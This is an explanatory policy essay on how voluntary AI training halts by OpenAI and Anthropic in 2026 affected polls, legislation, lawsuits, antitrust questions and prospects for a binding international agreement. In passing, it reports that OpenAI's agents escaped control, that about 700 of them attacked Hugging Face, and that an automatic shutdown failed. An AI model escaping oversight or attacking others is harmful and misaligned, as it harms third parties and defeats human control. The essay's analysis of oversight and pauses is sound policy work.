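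Opinion in the first half of 2026 was similar. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group that campaigns for AI regulation, lists a March Ipsos poll in which 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also from March, found that a slight majority thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. In May, Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported an Economist/YouGov survey in which 71% held that view.

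The best-known poll from the period of the halts is by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research centre NORC. According to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults between September 24 and 28 and found that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too fast, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. The share was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans.

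Only one question was worded identically in two of these polls. It comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) and asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI.

| Interviews | Question | Result | Halts announced by then | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–August 2025 | Temporary pause on AI that outperforms humans at most tasks, until regulation is stronger | 67% in favour, 16% opposed | None | Verasight |
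| February–March 2026 | Government action to regulate AI | 65% too little, 8% too much | None | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| March 2026 | AI development needs to slow down | 66% agreed | None | Public Citizen |
| May 2026 | Pace of AI development | 71% too fast | None | Tech Newsday |
| June–July 2026 | Government action to regulate AI | 68% too little, 8% too much | None | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
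| September 24–28, 2026 | Pace of AI development in the United States | 64% too fast, 8% too slow | The summer halts, and OpenAI's second during the interviews | Labow |

In the last column of results, the 71% in May and the 64% in September come from different pollsters, who used different samples and wording. A seven-point gap between two such polls is quite ordinary, so it isn't good evidence that the halts calmed people down. The rise from 65% to 68% in the Annenberg surveys doesn't show an effect of the halts either, because both rounds came before the public heard of any halt. Each round had about 1,300 respondents, so a difference of up to about 3.6 points could easily be chance.

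The polls show a large majority for slower development or more regulation throughout, with no sign that support collapsed after companies began voluntary halts. If those halts had reduced demand for rules as much as the nudge did in Hagmann's first experiment, the September figure would probably have been closer to 50%. The polls could have missed smaller effects in either direction.

The September poll also suggests that public concern produced so little legislation because neither party has convinced the public that it has the right approach to AI, so politicians risk fairly little by ignoring the issue. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and that 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of the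 subject. But only 23% trusted the Democrats to do a better job than the Republicans, while 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. The Annenberg Public Policy Center sees an opportunity for whichever party can win the public over.

### Congress and the White House

Pressure from Congress came before the first public announcement of a halt. On August 10, Senator Bernie Sanders threatened Senate action against AI companies that failed to slow down. OpenAI announced its slowdown just over a week later, and TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) raised the question of how much the threat had influenced it. The threat can't have caused the two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which took place in late July, but it may have influenced when and how OpenAI told the public.

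If it did, OpenAI was behaving as Malhotra and colleagues would expect of a firm that hopes to forestall a law. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), an article from The Conversation, made this charge in September, arguing that a slowdown could delay strict legislation such as Sanders's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would also temporarily pause advanced AI development. It also said that expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could stop smaller competitors from catching up, and that a pause might be a convenient excuse if progress was slowing anyway. The last suggestion now looks less plausible, since OpenAI released stronger models in November.

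Delay can be harmful even when self-regulation is sincere. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a mathematical model of firms, activists and regulators, finds that self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays. Delaying a rule about egg production by a year does limited harm, but if forecasters are right that AI could automate its own research in 2027, an AI law that is a year late may arrive after the period it was meant to govern.

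The Trump administration, however, did not cite the companies' restraint as its reason for doing nothing. On the weekend of September 26, just after OpenAI's second halt, Trump told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". He said people asking for a slowdown wanted to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot". Condon says Trump believes fears about AI are overblown. That same week, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to share information about AI dangers.

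Trump's argument was about competition and would have been much the same if no company had halted. It doesn't seem to reflect what most voters want. In the September poll, slightly fewer than half of adults said competing with China should be a high priority for the government's approach to AI.

No prominent official seems to have said publicly that the halts made a law unnecessary. Such a statement would be the clearest sign of false reassurance. Sacks came closest when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, which treats voluntary restraint as a substitute for rules. But he had already opposed such rules. Officials may also have reasons they don't give publicly, and when nobody introduces a bill, there is no record of why.

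By early December, Congress had still not acted. AIAIAI.FYI's summary of Axios reporting, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), notes that no new laws had followed the companies' earlier calls for regulation.

### The states and the courts

States and private groups did more. In December a Californian legislator introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which includes a compute cap and a lag. Its sponsors went ahead after four halts by the two leading companies, which suggests that the halts had not made legislators complacent. But California had regulated AI before 2026, so legislators might well have introduced the bill without the halts.

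Two lawsuits in November show the difference between reacting to an incident and reacting to a company's own warnings. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging, according to the *Los Angeles Times*, that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. That complaint is about what the agents did in July and would make sense whether or not OpenAI had then paused its training, although a court might treat the pause and the repairs as signs that better safeguards had been possible all along.

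Four days earlier, Public Citizen and other nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. *Claims Journal* reported that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. This is an example of the alarm mechanism, and in court a developer's admission is stronger evidence than the same claim from a critic. The suit may also discourage companies from being frank about why they pause, since their lawyers may advise them to describe the next halt as routine maintenance.

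### Regulatory capture and self-interest

Sacks has repeatedly called the companies' proposals "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to suit itself instead of the public. According to Olson, Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley argue that a slowdown negotiated by the leading laboratories could preserve their lead. Sacks also argued in December that compliance costs would burden small developers more than large ones, AIAIAI.FYI reports.

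The political scientist Dave Karpf, writing from the other side of politics, reaches a similar view of Anthropic's motives in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". He argues that every proposal in the September essay would benefit Anthropic and that the company would revise any that got in its way. He considers embedded evaluators useless without the force of law, because they would either hope to be hired by the company they were checking or lack the skill and resources to challenge it. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at the energy company Enron.

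Sacks and Karpf both suspect the companies of self-interest, but they draw opposite conclusions. Sacks wants less regulation because the companies would write it, while Karpf wants the government to write and enforce it so that the companies can't. Suspicion of the companies' motives is therefore not by itself a reason to support or oppose a law.

The charge of regulatory capture is also hard to reconcile with the charge that companies pause to avoid regulation, since a company can only capture rules that exist. But both charges could be true of different laws. Anthropic may welcome a requirement for audits that it already carries out and fear a ban on superintelligence. A voluntary slowdown would help with both by making the company look responsible enough to consult. The most useful evidence is what a company does when a specific bill would cost it money, so the Center for AI Safety's accusation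 that Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills is more damaging than any argument about the tone of Amodei's essays.

A proposal can serve its proposer's interests and still be good. Amodei's 60-to-90-day waiting period would slow Anthropic's research as well as its rivals'. The investor Gavin Baker, whom Olson quotes as an opponent of concentrated control over AI, thought Amodei was surely sincere but said the proposals would be good for Amodei's business in the long term.

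As early as August 2023, 82% of voters in a YouGov poll listed by Public Citizen did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves. This distrust makes it much harder for a company to falsely reassure people with a halt. It also makes a halt less effective as a warning, because people who think every warning is marketing will learn little from one. Olson concludes that the lack of trust makes swift oversight unlikely, even though most people agree that the industry needs it. On this account, the companies' halts failed to produce rules because people disbelieved them, rather than because people were falsely reassured.

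### Britain and the European Union

Polls in Britain fit the same pattern. After a week of warnings about AI in September, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* found public concern rising. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reported at the start of October that three in five Britons disliked the big AI companies. Neither result suggests that the public gave OpenAI much credit for its second halt, announced a few days before.

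The European Union is a poor test of how pauses affect demand for rules because it already had a binding law. It adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the Act's obligations for the most capable general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, a year before OpenAI announced its first halt. The halts could still affect how strictly officials enforce the Act.

### Separating the halts from the incidents

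Demand for rules in the United States seems to have stayed high among the public and risen among the people who write bills and file lawsuits. The federal government's resistance did not change much. But these trends are weak evidence of the halts' effect, because most halts followed alarming incidents. If an escape raises demand by ten points and the halt that follows lowers it by four, polls will show a rise of six, and the halt will seem harmless or even helpful although it reduced support.

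September 25 is the hardest case for separating the effect of a pause from that of other news. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites, then announced within hours that it was pausing training, so no survey could show which announcement people were reacting to. The AP-NORC interviews began the day before, so an analyst with the date of each interview could compare early answers with later ones. But that would measure the effect of all of that day's news, and people who answer a survey on its first day may differ from those who answer later.

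OpenAI's August halt offers a better chance to measure how a pause affects public opinion, because the attack on Hugging Face became public in July and OpenAI did not announce the halt until August 18. Polls asking the same question every few days would have shown the effect of the attack first and the effect of the halt some weeks later. But OpenAI announced new safeguards along with the halt, so even these polls could not have separated the effect of the pause from that of the safeguards.

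Anthropic's delay of its next model is the clearest case for studying how a pause alone affects public demand for rules, because no incident prompted it. Comparing polls from just before and just after November 30 would come closest to measuring that effect. But other company leaders were calling for limits on AI at almost the same time, and many people will not have heard of the delay. Pollsters would need to ask respondents what they had heard before asking what rules they wanted.

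A survey experiment could separate the two causes. Researchers would randomly assign people to read about an escape, a halt, both or neither. Everyone would then answer the same questions about whether they support a particular bill, how dangerous AI is and how well companies are handling it. Comparing the group that read only about the escape with the group that read about both would show what the halt adds.

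If 65% of one group supports the bill, such an experiment would need only about 170 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point drop, similar to the one in Hagmann's first experiment. Detecting a 5-point drop with the same probability would take nearly 1,500 per group. An additional group could read that every leading company had stopped, which should weaken support most if Malhotra and colleagues' result carries over to AI. Another could read that the halt would delay dangerous models by only a few days, which should restore support.

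Researchers would have to survey the same people repeatedly to find out whether an effect lasts. *Do personal climate actions crowd out collective action and policy support?* used four annual surveys in Australia, with a sample of 2,778, to study this question for climate change. Surveys about AI would need to be weeks apart rather than years.

Legislators are harder to study because there are few of them and they seldom explain why they drop a proposal. Researchers could still track how many sponsors each bill gains or loses after a halt, whether amendments weaken it, and whether speakers at hearings cite voluntary pauses as a reason to wait. They could also repeat the experiment with legislative staff, as Malhotra and colleagues did with officials. If reading about a halt made staff less interested in a bill but did not have that effect on voters, public polls would miss the reassurance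 most likely to affect legislation.

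## How weak pauses can help or hinder a binding agreement

Even if a pause doesn't change public opinion, it may change what rival companies and governments are willing to sign. A binding agreement has legal force, outside checks and consequences for a breach, none of which the 2026 halts had. A weak pause could still make such an agreement more likely by convincing a rival that others would really stop, or less likely by giving officials something easier to settle for.

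### Pauses as costly signals

A government or company that says it wants an agreement may be bluffing. Rivals learn little from the statement because making it requires little sacrifice. They learn more from a pause if it requires a greater sacrifice than a bluffer would accept.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Beijing thinks there is a 30% chance that Washington seriously wants a deal. Washington then announces a pause that requires it to give up little. A serious government would do this 80% of the time and a bluffing one 40% of the time, so Beijing should raise its estimate to 46%. If the pause required giving up so much that a bluffing government would announce it only 5% of the time, while a serious one would still do so 80% of the time, the estimate should rise to 87%.

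The political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways to make a signal costly. A government can sink costs, by giving up something now that it can't recover, or tie its hands, by arranging to face a penalty later if it breaks its word. A voluntary halt sinks some costs because the company can't recover the lost training time, but it doesn't tie the company's hands, since the company can resume whenever it likes.

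For the signal to work, rivals must be able to see that work stopped and roughly how much the developer gave up by stopping. The second is often harder to see. Berkowitz reports that on September 12, Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public this year because it had too much safety work to do. But by the end of the month the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, as Basu (2026) notes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, so it may have given up much less than it appeared to.

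The halts are also weak signals that the companies are willing to coordinate. OpenAI stopped because its agents had escaped, and a company with no interest in coordination might have done the same to protect itself. Anthropic's delay of its next model is a clearer signal because no incident forced it, but Anthropic gave up little if the delay sets progress back by only two or three days, as the AI Futures Project estimates.

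Rivals also have to consider who is sending the signal. If Anthropic halted, OpenAI might learn something about Anthropic, but the Chinese government would learn very little about the US government, whose president said in September that he would not put on the brakes. Only a halt that the US government required or openly supported would be good evidence of American intentions.

### Focal points and rehearsals

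Companies that all want to slow down may still fail to do so because they can't agree on how. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people often solve such problems by picking whatever stands out. When he asked people where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if they could not communicate, many chose Grand Central Station at noon. A pause already in use can stand out in the same way. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period, for example, at least gives rivals a specific number they could copy right away.

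For this to work, everyone has to see the rule, understand when it applies and know that the others have seen it too. The last condition is called common knowledge. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave it as his reason for signing the July employee statement. Anthropic's rule only partly meets these conditions because Anthropic decides which models "advance the frontier". A competitor that adopted the same 14-day rule could apply it to far fewer models.

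A pause can also give developers practice in halting training. A treaty that required them to stop within an hour would achieve little if none of them knew how, and OpenAI discovered in September that its automatic shutdown did not work. Other companies and governments can learn from such a failure only if somebody records how long the stop took, which jobs kept running and who approved the restart, and then shares the record.

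Outside evaluators can also use a pause to practise verification. The best test would be for the company to hide some harmless training jobs and see whether the evaluators find them. If they find all ten of ten hidden jobs, their methods could still miss up to 26% of such jobs (at 95% confidence). If they find all 30 of 30, the miss rate is unlikely to be above 10%. A pause in which evaluators look and find nothing is much weaker evidence that their methods work, because nobody knows whether there was anything to find.

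### Conditional promises

A company that fears being overtaken can promise to pause development if its rivals do too. It gives up nothing if they refuse, and the objection that pausing alone is pointless doesn't apply.

Five laboratories might each be willing to stop after a certain number of others had stopped. If those numbers are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the first laboratory stops by itself, the second follows, and soon all five have stopped. If the first laboratory also needs one other to stop before it does, the numbers are 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and none of them stops, although all five would be content if everyone did. All five would then stop if any one of them paused unilaterally, or if each publicly promised to stop on the same date provided all the others did.

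The promise is safe only if a company can discover cheating and restart its own work before its lead runs out. A company with a three-month lead still has half of it if it catches a cheat after six weeks and restarts immediately, but if discovery takes four months, the rival has already overtaken it. Each side therefore has to check the other's compliance fairly quickly, which is difficult without inspectors already in place.

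The parties can limit this risk by starting small. Each stops for a week, checks that the others have stopped too, and then extends the halt. In 1962, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a similar approach to the Cold War, in which each side would announce small concessions in advance and continue them only if the other reciprocated.

Amodei has come close to a conditional promise. His refusal to adopt a longer waiting period without guarantees from competitors suggests that he might adopt one if he had them. But no rival can accept the offer until he names the competitors, says what counts as a guarantee and sets a date.

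### What companies and governments have agreed so far

People from competing AI companies signed the July statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. They asked for tools to pace AI development, but the statement does not commit their employers to anything. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, added that pacing works only if it is international, and that "a bad implementation can make things worse". Schulman wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved.

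The heads of four leading companies went a little further on September 12 by endorsing a slower pace, but they named no date, threshold or inspector. Legislators were then begging Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session to deal with AI, and Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms it had not chosen. Later that month, world leaders at the United Nations also called for pacing. Aguirre (2026) welcomed this in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* but said the situation was urgent enough to require practical solutions.

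On September 29, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is his preferred term for AI in general). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". Trump called it "morally binding", which in practice means it has no legal force. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its contents as voluntary commitments. Basu summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing, so the accord is not a pause.

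The hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents is the only one of these steps that involves both governments. The White House announced it in a fact sheet on President Xi's state visit in September. A report may help the other side prepare for a similar accident, but it does not limit what anyone trains. The hotline could also build trust gradually. If American intelligence learned of an incident in China and Beijing then reported it accurately, Washington would have some reason to believe Beijing's other reports.

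| Step in 2026 | Who took part | What they asked for or promised | Legal force | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee statement, July | 1,386 employees of frontier companies | American support for developing pacing tools | None | Whether the government acts |
| Company heads' statements, September 12 | Anthropic, SpaceXAI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | A slower pace | None | Nothing specific |
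| White House Accord, September 29 | Six American companies | Controls and audits, including outside evaluators | None | Whether each company has evaluators, though not how good they are |
| US–China hotline, September | Both governments | Reports of AI incidents | None from the announcement itself | Very little unless the governments publish the reports |

### How a weak measure can replace a strong one

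The accord shows how a voluntary measure might replace a law. According to Basu, it made self-regulation Washington's formal response to an alarming series of safety failures. David Sacks, by then an adviser to Trump, treated it as the end of the matter and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). Johnson appeared with Trump and the executives and promised "steady hands" but no legislation (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026).

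Two days after the signing, Belmore reported that a Republican objection had blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner (*Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, 2026). The Senate passed two of Warner's other bills, one on cybersecurity in health care and one on customer service at the tax authority.

Most of the resistance to the legislation came before the accord. In mid-September, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) already described the industry's warnings as running into political intransigence. On the morning of September 29, before the companies signed, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could introduce a joint bill before the November election. The accord probably gave opponents of regulation a better excuse but created few new opponents.

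The accord may have helped the case for a binding law a little. Amodei, who told reporters it was only "a start", cited it in November when he proposed a law that would make embedded evaluators compulsory. Companies that have publicly accepted outside evaluators will find it harder to argue that a law requiring them is unreasonable. However, Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. If so, a company could later claim that what it was already doing satisfied such a law.

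Weak measures can also set expectations too low. Negotiators often begin with what the parties already do, because nobody has to change much to accept it. If Anthropic's 14 days became the industry norm, legislators might well write 14 days into law, although Amodei recommends at least 60. A company that wants to avoid this can describe its rule as a trial and state in the same announcement what it thinks the law should require.

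A pause can also weaken a negotiator's position. If the United States stops first, it gives away part of what China might have made concessions to get. A short or conditional pause avoids most of this problem, since the other side has to offer something to make it last.

### Competition law

Companies that agree to pause together may also break antitrust law. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to competitors who agree to limit what they produce. Two companies that agreed not to train better models would limit competition on quality, which customers care about at least as much as price.

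Companies that agree to pause AI development could not easily defend the agreement under antitrust law on safety grounds. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978, because Congress had already decided that competition was good and a group of competitors could not decide otherwise. An agreement to pause AI would rest on much the same claim, that competition makes the product unsafe.

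Encouragement from the White House would not necessarily protect the companies either. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to support its price. The oil companies said that government officials had known and approved, but the Court held that this gave them no immunity.

European law explicitly bans agreements between companies that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Companies can claim an exemption if an agreement brings benefits that consumers share, but they must show that the restriction was necessary.

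A company that stops on its own does not risk breaking antitrust rules, but a conditional promise to stop is riskier. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had told investors how the company would raise its prices and what it would do if its only rival did not follow. The Commission treated this as an invitation to collude. "We will stop training if OpenAI does" has a rather similar form, though a regulator might be more sympathetic to the motive.

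These obstacles are serious for a private deal but not for a law. Competitors can legally lobby the government together and obey any rule it then imposes. Agreements on testing methods or on sharing information about accidents also carry much less legal risk than an agreement to limit training. If companies want to pause together before a law exists, Congress or regulators can protect them. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the US government used a Korean War-era law to let medical suppliers coordinate with less fear of competition claims.

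Competition law therefore gives companies that want a joint pause a reason to ask for a binding one. It also gives companies that don't want to pause a respectable excuse. An outsider could tell the two kinds of company apart by checking whether they have asked the authorities for permission.

### Pausing now in order to negotiate

People who think advanced AI is dangerous disagree about what to do first. The AI Futures Project would pause AI R&D now as a signal to China, and Lifland would then "try very hard" to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed, he would resume R&D slowly while looking for ways to slow China down.

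The strongest argument against this plan is that China could take advantage of the pause, negotiating for months while its laboratories caught up. During the nuclear test halt, the Soviet Union negotiated while preparing to resume testing. The threat to slow China down if talks fail may also weaken the signal, because Beijing could see the pause as the first step in a plan to keep it behind.

Lifland can reply that the pause is reversible. If the American lead is six months and talks have made no progress after two months, the United States can resume development with most of its lead intact. That seems right, provided the government sets the date for this decision in advance and can see what China is doing. The plan also needs the US government to order the pause, because no company can send this signal on its behalf.

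### Slowing down without stopping

Amodei rejects a pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because AI will bring great benefits, and because he believes careful developers can make it safe. He would slow down enough to be careful and rely on what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices spread to the rest. He says many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few of these conversations, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

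The events of September offer some evidence for this. Amodei called for embedded evaluators on the 12th, and 17 days later six companies had signed an accord that included outside evaluators. But signing an accord is easy, and the evidence that recruits change companies' behaviour is mostly his own account. He also admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that leading speeds up the whole field. An opponent can fairly say that this gives Anthropic a reason to race whatever it believes about safety.

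He answers that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue and parts of its lead for its mission, and that it "would stop" if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. That last promise depends on Anthropic's own beliefs, which no rival can observe. It would be more credible if the company published which test results would change its mind. His proposed legislation is a better answer because it would apply the same rules to every company and let the government block dangerous models.

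### Stopping under a verified treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft of the kind of treaty that Lifland would like a pause to produce. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence until people learn how to build it safely, which could take decades, but would let them keep using present AI.

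The United States and China would lead the coalition through an executive council, and other countries would join them. The main rules are as follows:

1. The treaty bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ operations.
2. Developers need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. Smaller runs are free.
3. Governments find existing AI chips, move them to monitored sites and track new ones from the factory.
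4. The treaty also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or would make violations harder to detect.
5. Members put pressure on countries that refuse to join, from export controls and sanctions up to disrupting dangerous projects.

The draft treaty's upper limit of 10²⁴ training operations is strict. California's proposed Keeping Human Control of AI Act exempts models trained with fewer than ten times that number, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, used about four times the treaty's limit. Developers could keep running such models but could not train new ones of that size. The low limit is also harder to enforce, because about 160 Nvidia H100s running at 40% of their top speed could reach it in six months, and that many chips could fit in a fairly small room. The draft therefore depends on gathering chips in places where inspectors can watch them.

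Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would give up the American lead and some useful AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. They also concede that it could create openings for authoritarian abuse, though they expect fewer than on the present course. The most obvious objection, which they admit, is that the political will for it does not exist. A plan that needs the United States and China to agree on nearly everything may do nothing in the next two years, when the danger may arrive.

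They answer that political will can appear suddenly and that leaders should have a text ready when it does. Waiting could also make verification impossible as chips spread and algorithms improve. They include a version that builds up in stages from present conditions, so their position leaves room for weaker steps at the start.

A pause by itself may not buy much time. One estimate is that a halt in the United States alone might buy about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a deal between the two countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years. The 1963 nuclear test ban took nearly five years to negotiate, so six months would cover about a tenth of a comparable negotiation. A unilateral pause could open talks, but it would have to be strengthened long before they ended.

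### Rejecting a slowdown

Sacks and others think slowing down is a mistake because adversaries without the same scruples will catch up. Some also consider it unrealistic because so much money is at stake. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, made a gentler version of the argument at the White House, saying that "trust and innovation are not in conflict". On this view, a company can make AI safer without delaying it.

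But coming first is no advantage if the winner can't control what it has built. OpenAI was one of the world's leading developers in July, when about 700 of its agents attacked another company. The argument about adversaries also doesn't apply to a halt that the adversaries follow too.

Opponents of a slowdown can reply that a mutual halt works only as well as it can be verified, and that China has publicly dismissed the idea. This is a strong argument against a long American halt without China, and most supporters of a pause accept it, but it is a weak argument against negotiating or against a halt much shorter than the American lead. If China's refusal is the reason not to slow down, both supporters and opponents of a pause should be interested in seriously testing whether it would refuse a concrete offer.

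### A formula for weighing the effects

Suppose there is a chance *p* of a binding agreement that would lower the risk of catastrophe by *B* percentage points. Without a pause, the expected reduction in risk is *p* × *B*. A pause lowers risk directly by *a* points and changes the chance of an agreement by *Δp*, so the expected reduction becomes *a* + (*p* + *Δp*) × *B*. The difference is the pause's total effect:

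change in risk reduction = *a* + *Δp* × *B*

Suppose a weak pause directly reduces risk by 0.1 percentage points and a binding agreement would reduce it by 5. If the pause makes an agreement 2 percentage points less likely, the expected loss is 0.02 × 5, or 0.1 points, which cancels the direct benefit. If it lowers the likelihood by more than that, the pause increases risk overall. If the pause instead makes an agreement 2 points more likely, its total benefit doubles to 0.2 points.

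The table gives the fall in the chance of an agreement that would cancel the benefit of a pause. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Direct reduction in risk (*a*) | Agreement removes 2 points | Agreement removes 5 points | Agreement removes 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 points | 1 point | 0.4 points | 0.2 points |
| 0.1 points | 5 points | 2 points | 1 point |
| 0.5 points | 25 points | 10 points | 5 points |
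| 1 point | 50 points | 20 points | 10 points |

Nobody can measure a two-point change in the chance of a treaty, but the formula still shows which beliefs the answer depends on. For a very weak pause (the top row), the direct benefit hardly matters, and the answer depends almost entirely on the pause's political effects. A pause that removes one point of risk is worth having unless it does a great deal of political damage.

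The starting chance *p* drops out of the formula, but it still matters because a pause can't reduce the chance of a binding agreement by more than *p*. If that chance is only 1%, a pause can destroy at most 0.01 × 5, or 0.05 points, of expected risk reduction, so a pause with a direct benefit of 0.1 points would still be worthwhile. People who think a treaty is very unlikely therefore have little reason to fear that a pause will prevent one. A pause is most likely to replace a binding agreement when one is close to being adopted, for instance when a bill has enough votes and a well-timed promise could persuade a few legislators to wait.

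### Whether a binding agreement would lower risk

*B* is positive in the formula, but it might not be in practice. A badly written treaty could fix weak standards in place for years, drive research into secret military projects, or give a few governments dangerous control over AI. It could also collapse and release a burst of delayed progress. Like a voluntary pause, it could persuade people that the problem was solved.

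One can treat *B* as an average over good and bad agreements. If an agreement has a two-in-three chance of working and removing 10 points of risk, and a one-in-three chance of backfiring and adding 5, *B* is 5, as in the first example. If those chances are reversed, *B* is zero, and it no longer matters whether a pause makes an agreement more or less likely. If the odds are even worse, preventing the agreement would reduce risk on average. Someone who expects most AI treaties to backfire should therefore judge a pause very differently from Lifland or Scher and colleagues, even if they agree about every effect of the pause itself.

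A pause can also change how good the eventual agreement is. If it changes *B* by *ΔB*, the total effect becomes:

change in risk reduction = *a* + *Δp* × *B* + (*p* + *Δp*) × *ΔB*

Suppose the pause lowers the chance of an agreement from 10% to 9%, with *a* at 0.1 and *B* at 5 as before. If inspectors learned enough during the pause to make the agreement worth 6 points instead of 5, the total effect would be a gain of 0.14 points (0.1 − 0.05 + 0.09). If the pause instead led negotiators to copy a weak voluntary rule, making the agreement worth only 4 points, the total effect would be a loss of 0.04 points (0.1 − 0.05 − 0.09).
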